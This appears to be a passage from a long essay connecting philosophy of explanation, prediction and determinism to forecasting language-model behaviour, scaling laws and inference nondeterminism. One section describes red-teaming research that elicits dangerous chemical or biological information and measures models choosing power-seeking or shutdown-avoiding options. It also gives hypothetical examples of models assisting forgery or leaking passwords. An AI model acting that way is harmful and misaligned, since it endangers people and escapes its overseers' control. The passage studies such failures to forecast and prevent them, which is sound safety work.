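Here the conditions include that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws describe how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. In an adequate explanation of this "covering-law" form, E follows logically from the premises, the deduction needs at least one of the laws, and the premises are testable and true.

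A prediction can have the same form as an explanation. An argument explains an event E if we know that E has happened and then look for the premises, and it predicts E if we start with the premises and derive E before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore regarded the difference as practical, not logical.

Everyday explanations often don't give enough information to predict what they explain. Someone may say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, because the explanation contains no law and leaves out most of the conditions. "The model refused because the request mentioned a passport" has the same gaps.

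*Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (Hempel, 1965) split the thesis into two claims and defended the claim that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction. This is almost trivial for covering-law explanations, since anyone who had known the premises earlier could have deduced that the event would happen. Hempel thought it was true of other explanations too, because an acceptable answer to "why did this happen?" has to give good grounds for expecting the event with at least reasonable probability.

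He was less sure of the converse claim, that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation. Experiments may give us good reason to expect that a chemical will slow the growth of cancer cells, even if we don't know why it does.

### Syphilis and paresis

Michael Scriven argued against Hempel's claim that an adequate explanation of an event could also have predicted it. Paresis is a brain disease that only syphilis causes, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. If Jones has paresis, we can explain it by his untreated syphilis. But suppose that 10% of untreated patients develop paresis. A doctor who knew years earlier that Jones had untreated syphilis should have predicted that he would not get paresis, because that prediction would be right for nine such patients in ten.

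The explanation does support some predictions. People who have never had syphilis will not get paresis, and preventing syphilis will prevent paresis. The doctor can also raise her estimate of Jones's risk from zero to 10%. But she can't predict that Jones will get paresis, which is the event being explained.

By Hempel's standard, the syphilis does not adequately explain the paresis, because having syphilis gives no good grounds for expecting paresis. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), he had already discussed causal claims that don't fully specify their background conditions, such as the claim that a haystack burned because someone dropped a cigarette in it. A cigarette sets hay on fire only under further conditions, which nobody can fully state. He compared such a claim to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as it narrows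 down the location.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, showed that the paresis explanation can nevertheless be a valid deduction. Assume that the disease has deterministic causes. Then the argument is:

- Jones had untreated syphilis.
- There is some property H such that everyone with untreated syphilis and H gets paresis, and Jones had H.
- Therefore Jones got paresis.

H is much like one of Fodor's unknown completers. We believe that it exists because we assume deterministic causes, but our only evidence that Jones had it is that he developed paresis. The doctor could not have used that evidence beforehand. The symmetry thesis still holds in principle, since anyone who had known all the premises, including that Jones had H, could have predicted the paresis.

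Gijsbers adds that the 10% is irrelevant to explaining Jones's case. If H turned out to be smoking, and Jones smoked, our understanding of his illness would not depend on how many other patients smoke. But the percentage is the best guide for a doctor who doesn't know about H. Once researchers discover the role of smoking, she can ask her patients whether they smoke and predict each case.

A language model may have no such H, because the program that runs it often picks words partly at random. Philosophers have argued over a similar case from genetics. Two brown-eyed parents who each carry the variant for blue eyes have a brown-eyed child with probability 0.75. Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon thought that if the child has blue eyes, we understand this just as well as we would have understood the likelier outcome. Hugh Mellor objected that an explanation should show why the event had to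 happen, or nearly had to. Hempel at first required an explanation to make the event highly probable but, according to Gijsbers, later dropped this requirement. Without it, an explanation doesn't have to show that we should have expected the event. If a model refuses 97% of forgery requests and random word choice accounts for the rest, we can explain an occasional failure and predict about 30 failures in 1,000 requests, but we can't predict which requests will produce them.

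### Hempel's provisos

A covering-law prediction also needs an assumption that no other factors interfere. Hempel's example is a bar magnet broken in two, with the pieces hung close together on long threads. The theory of magnetism leads us to expect that the pieces will swing into a straight line. But a strong external magnetic field would turn them in another direction, and a draught might too. The prediction therefore assumes that only the forces the pieces exert on each other affect how they turn.

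Hempel used the term "proviso" for the assumption that the stated starting conditions leave out no factor that would affect the outcome. The predicted outcome follows from the theory, the starting conditions and the proviso together. Whether the proviso is true depends on which factors are present, not on what anyone knows, so it can be false even if a forecaster has used all the available evidence.

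The theory of magnetism cannot supply the proviso P, because it describes magnets, not whether someone has left a window open. Predicting a probability instead does not help, because the theory doesn't contain the frequency of draughts either. Newtonian mechanics can at least express the proviso, because its second law concerns the total force on a body. An astronomer can write that the total force on each of two stars is the gravitational pull of the other, but she still has to find out whether this is true of the stars she is observing.

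An explanation needs a proviso too, but the proviso is about a period that has ended, so the outcome provides evidence about whether it was true. When Uranus departed from the path astronomers had calculated, they suspected the pull of an unknown planet, and the discovery of Neptune in 1846 confirmed it. A forecaster has to assume her proviso before any such evidence exists. In *Aspects*, Hempel pointed out that predictions in astronomy also assume that no disturbance, such as an unexpected comet hitting Mars, will occur before the predicted event. Strictly speaking, then, no one predicts the future from information about the present alone.

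Blaming a false proviso for a failed prediction doesn't always lead to a discovery like Neptune. Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on tiny oil drops and concluded that all were multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges. Millikan replied that dust might have settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, the drops might have evaporated, or his battery might have weakened. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances and still got deviant results, which nobody has fully explained. Physicists eventually sided with Millikan because Ehrenhaft's results were not generally reproducible and Millikan's ideas worked in other applications.

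Hempel accepted that scientists cannot blame an unspecified disturbance every time a prediction fails. In normal periods of science, he thought, they consider only the kinds of disturbance that an accepted theory treats as relevant. An astronomer whose prediction fails will look for a magnetic force but not for telekinesis. No such theory limits the search when a prediction about a language model fails, and at least one of the thousands of features of a long conversation will nearly always seem a plausible cause.

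### The inexact sciences

Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences but not in the inexact ones. They counted engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact.

The generalisations of these fields are often "quasi-laws", which can have exceptions as long as there is an adequate explanation of what made each case exceptional. This condition resembles Pietroski and Rey's condition for hedged laws. According to *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, an article about Helmer's approach, he held that social scientists can treat quasi-laws like natural laws. He also held that a prediction doesn't need a strict logical derivation, and that the conditions for a good prediction differ from those for a good explanation.

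Suppose 70 of the last 100 patients who had a certain operation went home within a week. A manager planning next week's beds can expect the next patient to do the same, even if she has no idea why the other 30 stayed longer, because she only needs grounds that favour this outcome over the alternatives. To explain why a particular patient went home within a week, a doctor has to find out what distinguished him from those 30, and the 70% figure doesn't help with that. In this respect the prediction can rest on weaker grounds than the explanation, although the doctor has the advantage of knowing how the case turned out.

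If predictions don't have to be deductions, a forecaster can use sources that could not serve as premises in a covering-law argument, such as expert judgement. An experienced nurse may recognise which patients will recover slowly without being able to state a rule, and the hospital can check how often she is right. Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher also recommended "pseudo-experiments", in which researchers study a simulation instead of the real situation. In operational gaming, for instance, people play the decision-makers in an imagined conflict.

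Both methods suit learned systems fairly well. Developers can ask experts to predict in writing what a model will do, then test the model and score the predictions. They can also run a copy of the model in a staged situation. Unlike the players in a war game, the copy is the same system that customers will use, so only the situation is artificial, though distribution shift is still a risk.

### Prediction without explanation

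Machine learning has made the reverse case, prediction without explanation, common. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, begin with AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had struggled with this problem for decades. In the 14th round of a regular prediction contest, AlphaFold2's predicted structures overlapped with the experimentally determined ones by about 90% on average. Greg Bowman, who directs a project that simulates protein folding, complained that the network doesn't explain how proteins fold.

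Boge and colleagues summarise an argument by Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović that machine learning is unsuitable for explanation because its models are opaque and "theory-agnostic". A model is theory-agnostic when its builders treat the process behind the data as unknown and don't try to represent its causes. Traditional statistical models include theoretical assumptions, which may allow researchers to interpret their predictions causally.

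Scientists have often valued explanations because they lead to predictions. Srećković and her co-authors argue that machine learning breaks this connection by providing predictions without explanations. In their view, explanation still has a purpose, since people also want it to understand the world, cope with its complexity and satisfy their curiosity. They expect science to divide into research that aims only at prediction and research that still looks for explanations.

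Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, consider the more radical possibility that science could rest on the "naked prediction" of machine learning alone, with explanation as just another aspect of predictive performance. Two other contributors to the special issue, Carlos Zednik and Hannes Boelsen, see more room for explanation. They argue that tools for explaining a network's outputs can help scientists form hypotheses about the world, for example by finding small changes to an input that would change the output. Florian Boge, another contributor, is more pessimistic because he thinks networks are opaque both in how they work and in what they have learned, so a network might make a real discovery that its users could not understand.

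None of this refutes Hempel's claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. AlphaFold2 is a counterexample to the converse, that every adequate prediction could have served as an explanation, which Hempel had left open decades earlier. Predictions made without an explanation are still vulnerable to distribution shift, which is harder to foresee without one. The danger is greatest when the predictions are about people. Pardo-Guerra (2026) doubts that machine learning will transform social science, partly because social classifications are unstable. For example, people who learn how a bank's network sorts borrowers may change how they fill in the form.

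### Predicting the world and predicting the network

Boge and colleagues point out that AlphaFold2 doesn't explain how proteins fold and that its own functioning also needs explaining. Similarly, we can use a network to predict something in the world, or we can try to predict what the network will do, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

A network that answers "no rain" every day is perfectly predictable but useless as a weather forecaster. An accurate network is predictable wherever we already know the right answer. If a model gets 95% of multiplication problems right, we can expect it to answer 408 when someone asks for 17 × 24. But we can't tell from its accuracy which problems it will get wrong or what wrong answers it will give. An otherwise successful image classifier can completely misclassify a picture after a change too small for a person to see.

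A model's accuracy doesn't help answer many questions about safety, such as whether the model will refuse a request or do something nobody asked for. These are questions about the model itself, and there is no right answer in the outside world from which to infer what it will do.

### Which explanations of an output are predictive?

People usually explain a model's output after seeing it. Whether the explanation has predictive content depends on whether it identifies something they could have observed beforehand and whether it implies anything about other inputs.

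Boge and colleagues describe a framework by David Watson, Luciano Floridi and others that makes the second condition precise, using Judea Pearl's definitions of necessary and sufficient causes. A factor's sufficiency is the probability that introducing it would produce the outcome in cases where both are absent. Its necessity is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the factor in cases where both are present. In the invented figures above, untreated syphilis has a necessity of 1 for paresis and a sufficiency of only about 0.1, so it supports firm predictions about who will not develop paresis but only weak ones about who will.

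Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application and the bank says this was because the applicant's income was below £20,000. To check, its analysts take 200 approved applications with higher incomes, lower only the stated income to below £20,000, and run them again. The network turns down 190, so the estimated sufficiency is 0.95. The analysts can now predict that the network would reject about 95% of further approved applications from the same pool if they made the same change. If they had shown only that this applicant would have got the loan with an income of £21,000, they could predict the outcome if she reapplied with that income and nothing else changed, but not the outcome for anyone else.

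By contrast, suppose the developers say that their model helped with a forgery "because the context outweighed its training to refuse". If they can measure the two influences only by seeing whether the model complied, the explanation has no predictive content. If the model had refused, they could have said that its training outweighed the context. They infer the context's greater weight from the outcome, as with Jones's property H. But the developers can't tell which conversations are at risk, whereas Jones's doctor knew which of her patients were.

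## What kind of determinism does prediction need?

Assuming that paresis has deterministic causes did not help the doctor predict which of her patients would develop it. A deterministic system may be unpredictable even to someone who knows a great deal about it, and a partly random system can sometimes be predicted. People tend to suppose otherwise, and they are mistaken partly because "determinism" has several meanings.

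### Four claims called determinism

Writers use the word for at least four claims:

- The present state of the world, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later.
- The same conditions always lead to the same outcome.
- Every event has a cause.
- Anyone with all the laws and a precise enough description of the past could predict any event as precisely as they liked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses "determinism" for the claim about the present state and the laws, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *The Ambiguity of "Determinism"*, the economist Hodgson separates the other three claims and considers them logically independent. He accepts only the claim that every event has a cause, because he thinks science has to keep looking for causes.

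Laplace took predictability to follow directly from determinism. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse the data. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to such an intelligence.

Real forecasters have to measure the present state, and their measurements contain errors. In one invented system, the state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step. If the result is 1 or more, the system drops the 1 and keeps the fraction. The system is deterministic because each state fixes the next. But if a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by one millionth, her error also doubles at each step. It is about 0.001 after 10 steps and about a half after 19, when her prediction is no better than a guess. To predict 20 steps further, she would need a measurement about a million times more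 precise. Systems that magnify small differences like this are called chaotic, and the weather is the usual example.

*Ernest Nagel on Determinism as a Guiding Principle* (van Strien, 2022) discusses another gap that the philosopher Ernest Nagel found in Laplace's reasoning. The laws of mechanics let a forecaster calculate later positions and momenta from earlier ones. To reach a conclusion in other terms, the forecaster also needs principles that connect those terms to positions and momenta. Similarly, someone who had calculated every word of a model's reply would still need a way to decide whether the reply was harmful.

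A more promising claim for forecasters is that the same conditions always lead to the same outcome, so that they could observe A and predict B. Hodgson argues that, strictly speaking, this regularity can hold only if A includes everything in the universe that might influence B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a complete description of the solar system a month ago would not be enough to predict whether Mary stays outside tonight to admire a star, because the star's light was still on its way. Jenann Ismael adds that a full description of the world's state also needs a clause stating that there is nothing else, so even Laplace's form of determinism requires Hempel's proviso.

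"Every event has a cause" is weaker still. It does not identify the cause of any event or imply that the same cause will act tomorrow. Hodgson also points out that the claim is compatible with causes that fix only the probabilities of their effects.

Prediction doesn't require determinism. Even if gas molecules move partly at random, we can still predict that the gas will spread evenly through its container. A forecaster needs a relation between things she can observe and the outcome she cares about, and it has to hold often enough in the cases she will meet. She may be unable to find such a relation even in a deterministic system.

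### Determinism as a working rule

Many scientists work as if determinism were true, even though they can't prove it. Methodological determinism is the rule of looking for the conditions on which every outcome depends, without asserting that the world is deterministic. According to van Strien, Nagel thought determinism was ultimately a guiding principle of this kind in every field from quantum physics to the social sciences. He also argued that nobody could establish beyond doubt that an event happened by pure chance. To show that an atom decayed by pure chance, a physicist would have to show that no satisfactory theory could ever explain the decay.

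Immanuel Kant called determinism a "regulative" principle. In *The Status of Determinism*, Bennett (1963) takes this to mean that we can neither prove nor disprove it, although each successful explanation slightly supports it and each failed search slightly weakens it. To accept the principle is to accept advice to keep looking for explanations. Bennett compares this with advice to assume that there is gold in every river bed, which would also make people work harder but would certainly lead them into error, because some river beds are known to contain none. A failed search for an explanation, however, cannot show that an event has none.

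But Bennett doubts that scientists have to believe in determinism to follow this advice. He imagines two scientists, K and H. K thinks every event falls under an exceptionless law, while H thinks the best available laws hold in very nearly every case. Their law about sulphates fails once, for one sample of copper sulphate, and nobody can reproduce the failure. H suspects that it was a genuine exception, but to test this he has to search for an explanation just as hard as K does. If the search fails, both will keep the law, since scientists don't abandon well-supported laws because of a single unrepeatable result. H can say why he keeps it, but K has to claim that something was wrong with the experiment, even if there were witnesses and photographs and his only evidence of an error is that the result did not recur.

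Suppose the records of a customer-service model show that it once gave out another customer's password, and 500 reruns of the same conversation don't reproduce the failure. Its developers should look for a cause, whether or not they believe there must be one. But they shouldn't copy the chemists in treating the event as negligible. One exception does little harm to a law about sulphates, but a company whose model holds a million conversations a month needs to know whether such failures happen once in a thousand conversations or once in a billion. The working rule that there is some condition on which the failure depends is equally compatible with both rates.

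### A thousand answers to the same question

A trained language model looks like an ideal case for determinism. Once training ends, the numbers in the network stay fixed. The network takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Usually it chooses at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. But users can often set a value called the temperature to zero, which makes the program always choose the most probable token. The same question should then get the same answer every time.

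In practice, a language model run at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The lab's researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

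The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. When Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was identical every time. The calculations that produce a model's answers don't normally depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Thinking Machines therefore rejected the explanation, which many engineers believed, that the order varies at random because chips run many calculations in parallel and some finish before others.

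The answers varied because the server was also handling other users' requests. It processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. When the server is busy, the batches are larger, which slightly changes the totals. Presumably this changes the chosen token only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but one such change can change the rest of the answer. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. This made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

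This is a successful use of methodological determinism, since the researchers did not dismiss the variation as noise and found what it depended on. It also shows that some claims about determinism can be true of a system while others are false. Given all the requests in a batch, the server's calculations were deterministic, and every difference between answers had a cause. But the same prompt did not always get the same answer, because the answer also depended on the other requests in the batch. Users could not have predicted the differences because they could not see those requests.

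After the repair, a user could predict the answer to this prompt by running it once, although a different chip or software version might still change the result. That is useful for reproducing a failure, but it doesn't show how the model will answer another prompt, such as "Who was Richard Feynman?" To predict a fixed function's output for an input nobody has tried, a forecaster still needs some generalisation about how the function behaves.

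### Chances in a determined system

Probabilistic determinism is the view that conditions fix the probabilities of outcomes, but not each single outcome. A model that chooses its words at random and refuses 97% of forgery requests seems to fit this view. However, the random numbers usually come from a program that calculates them from a starting number, called a seed, so the seed, the exact prompt and the rest of the server's state together fix the reply. The 3% chance of compliance may then be a fact about the model or only a measure of our ignorance.

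Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, sets out the argument that objective chance is incompatible with determinism. Suppose that at noon a model has a 3% chance of complying with the next request. Anything with a chance above zero is possible, so the model might comply and might not. There are then two possible worlds with the same laws and the same state at noon, and the model complies in only one of them. But in a deterministic world, the laws and the state at noon allow only one future.

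One reply comes from the mathematics of gambling devices. On a wheel of fortune with equal red and black sections, the initial speed of a spin determines the colour at which the wheel stops. A tiny increase in speed changes red to black, and another changes it back. People can't control their spins that finely, so their speeds are spread smoothly over a range that contains many red and black bands. Neighbouring bands are about equally likely, so about half of the spins end on red, whatever the exact spread of speeds. Henri Poincaré had this idea in the 1890s, and Strevens has developed it in most detail. Strevens argues that such stable proportions are good candidates for objective chances. Bradley notes that each spin still has one speed and one outcome, and that the result depends on dividing the outcomes into red and black rather than more finely.

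Other philosophers follow David Hume in treating chances as part of the best summary of the world's events. On one version, the summary consists of Newton's laws, a statement that the universe began in a highly ordered state, and a probability distribution over the ways it could have begun. Together these imply chances for particular events. Bradley is not convinced that this avoids the problem, because the universe began in only one way. He argues that if the laws really allowed other beginnings, the world does not seem deterministic, and if they didn't, it is unclear how any chance could be other than zero or one.

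He finds more promise in the idea that chance and possibility are relative to a level of description. Two boxes of gas can have the same temperature and pressure although their molecules are in different places, so a description that gives only the temperature may leave open what a description of every molecule would settle. Likewise, if we describe a conversation by its prompt and sampling temperature, both refusal and compliance are possible. If we add the seed and the contents of the batch, only one is. Critics such as Jonathan Schaffer reply that only chances at the most fundamental level are real, and Bradley answers that they first need to show there is such a level.

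Like the doctor with her 10%, a forecaster can use the 3% rate while this dispute continues, as long as she doesn't know the hidden condition, which here is the seed. Whether the rate will stay at 3% matters more to her, and the dispute about chance does not settle that.

She also has to be careful about what a rate implies for single cases. Saka argues in *Statistical Determinism* that statistical laws can themselves fix individual outcomes. Suppose it is a law that 60% of the customers in a certain cafeteria overeat, and 100 customers will come today. If the first 40 don't overeat, the 41st must for the law to hold. This follows if the law is about the exact proportion among those 100 people. But a tester who says that a model complies 3% of the time doesn't normally mean that it complies with exactly 30 of every 1,000 requests. If she treats the requests as independent, 970 refusals in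 a row give her good evidence that her 3% estimate was too high, and no reason to expect the model to comply with the next 30 requests.

Strevens made a stronger claim, which Gijsbers reports and disputes, that a probabilistic explanation of a determined event is often better than a deterministic one, even when both are available. Suppose somebody spins the wheel 500 times and it stops on red between 200 and 300 times. A deterministic explanation could list all 500 speeds and calculate where each spin ended. A probabilistic one would mention only the equal sections and the high probability that the speeds were smoothly spread. If each spin has an even chance of red, the number of reds falls outside that range in fewer than one in 100,000 sets of 500 spins. Strevens prefers the probabilistic explanation because it leaves out details that made no difference to the result.

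His example from biology is a drought on one of the Galápagos islands in 1976, after which the average beak size of the island's finches increased. The only food left was large, tough nuts, and birds with bigger beaks were better at cracking them. On Strevens's view, adding what happened to each bird would make this explanation worse. Gijsbers disagrees. Suppose the average would have fallen if four particular large-beaked finches had not narrowly escaped predators. Someone who wants to understand why the average rose on that island that year would want to know about the four escapes.

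Even if Gijsbers is right about explanation, the probabilistic account is better for prediction. He accepts that it can yield predictions about the next drought and that the birds' life stories may not.

### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and the model never fails. If p is the probability of failure in each test and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. She can find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with her result by setting this equal to 0.05:

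(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.001.

The failure rate is therefore below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were 0.1% or more, a clean record would occur at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability would also depend on what she had reason to believe before the tests.

At a rate of 0.1%, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The true number may be zero, and the tests can't distinguish between these possibilities. She would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure per million uses. Even then, if the rate were exactly one in a million, the probability of at least one failure in the next million uses would be 63%.

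The calculation assumes that the tests and the later uses come from the same mixture of cases and are independent of one another. The developer can easily overestimate how many independent tests she has. If the 3,000 tests consist of 300 requests, each in ten slightly different wordings, and the wording never affects the result, she has only 300 tests, and the limit is about 1%. If she sends one prompt 3,000 times to a model that always gives it the same answer, she has one test. If the model chooses its words at random, she learns the failure rate for that prompt but nothing about other prompts. No number of extra tests of the same kind will correct for a distribution shift.

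### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how likely a failure was. One prompt might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a billion, but a single attempt at each will almost certainly produce a harmless answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in probability to forecast failures that never occurred in testing.

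They begin by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then ask how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. For each probability p they calculate a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that for many kinds of distribution the share of prompts above a high score falls in a simple way. The logarithm of the share is roughly a straight-line function of the score. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

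An invented example makes the procedure easier to follow. In a test with 1,000 prompts, suppose that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻³. The exponent has halved, from 6 to 3, as the share fell by a factor of ten. On a straight line in these units, it halves again with each further factor of ten:

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability at or above | Where the number comes from |
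|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| Top 0.1% | 10⁻³ | Test |
| Top 0.01% | 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3% | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18% | Forecast |

One answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would very probably show no failures. But among 100,000 prompts from the same source, the developers should expect the worst one to succeed about 18% of the time.

The danger can also come from many prompts that are each unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability that at least one does is about 63%.

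To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with measurements on sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all from 2024. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers and judging each one.

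Forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low can lead developers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

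In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per prompt, and counted how many contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When no test prompt worked more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

Another experiment used about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before users talk to it. With each one, the model answered questions with two options, one of which involved something like gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers counted a system prompt as causing a misaligned action if the model gave that option a probability above 0.5. With random sampling off, the model would choose that option every time, so each outcome is determined. The probabilities are still useful because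 they show how close each system prompt comes to causing a misaligned action. When no test prompt had caused one, forecasts of how often later prompts would do so were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does in a real task.

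All of this assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. Their simulated attackers also didn't learn from their failures, although real attackers do. Since the line depends on just ten prompts, a few unusual ones can tilt it. A test set may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear.

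Another obstacle is that measuring a probability of one in a million by repeated sampling takes millions of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes importance sampling, which needs fewer. The method steers the model to produce harmful answers more often, then weights each answer to correct for the steering. If the steered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. Developers could use such estimates in the forecasts.

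Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets of prompts up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Popular models receive billions of prompts a day, so a forecast from 1,000 test prompts would have to extend at least three orders of magnitude further. The researchers expect the method to work at that scale, because the line would be only somewhat longer on a logarithmic scale. Checking this directly would require running billions of prompts, which the method is meant to avoid.

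## How far can neural scaling laws be extrapolated?

A scaling law relates a model's error to its size, data or computation, and it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Developers fit this line to the results of smaller training runs and extend it to forecast the error of a model they have not yet trained. They can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they rely on these forecasts to decide how large it should be.

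### The formula and its clause

The error in these formulas is the loss. A language model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the probability was 1/8, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. The training loss is the average over the training text, and the test loss is the average over text kept out of training. The two are nearly equal if training uses each piece of text only once.

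Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. As long as neither data nor computation was in short supply, the test loss L followed a power law:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters. The exponent α, about 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls, and N₀, about 8.8 × 10¹³, is the size at which the formula gives a loss of 1. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

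The loss can't keep falling towards zero, because nobody could predict every word of a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The researchers estimated A, B, E, α and β from more than 400 training runs.

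Either formula is a ceteris-paribus law, and its clause has to hold at least four things fixed:

- **Data.** Kaplan's constants are for one collection of web pages and one way of dividing text into tokens. On other kinds of text, the same models had a loss that was higher by a roughly constant amount.
- **Architecture.** Both laws are for transformers, the usual design for language models. Within that design, Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with little effect, so the law is invariant under that intervention.
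- **Learning-rate schedule.** The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Engineers usually raise it during a warm-up period and then lower it.
- **Way of counting parameters.** N may or may not include the embeddings, the part of the network that turns each token into a list of numbers.

The count is not a feature of the network, only of how researchers describe it, but it turned out to matter a great deal.

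### Kaplan against Hoffmann

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less data. Developers want to know how the best N grows with C. In Hoffmann's formula, the best split is the one where a small percentage increase in N, with the matching decrease in D, no longer changes the loss. That requires

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Substituting D = C/(6N) gives a best model size proportional to C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and data should grow at the same rate.

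Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal model size grows in proportion to computation raised to a power, a, of 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and estimated a at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With 100 times the computation, an exponent of 0.73 means training a model about 29 times larger on 3.5 times the data, while an exponent of 0.50 means training a model ten times larger on ten times the data.

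Developers had mostly followed the first recommendation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each learned from about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of Gopher's computation, and they trained one, Chinchilla, to check. Putting both models into their formula shows why they expected it to win:

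| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. This was a success for extrapolation, because Chinchilla's training budget was nearly 200 times the largest budget in one of the three sets of experiments, which was 3 × 10²¹ operations. But it was a single comparison, and other things were not quite equal, since Chinchilla had a different optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of text.

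The stated uncertainty was less impressive. For the third method, Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, which excludes the estimates from their other two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of their data and obtained corrected constants that imply an exponent of 0.51. A range like theirs measures how much the estimate varies when one resamples the same runs and refits them in the same way, but not any error in the method itself.

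### What had not been equal

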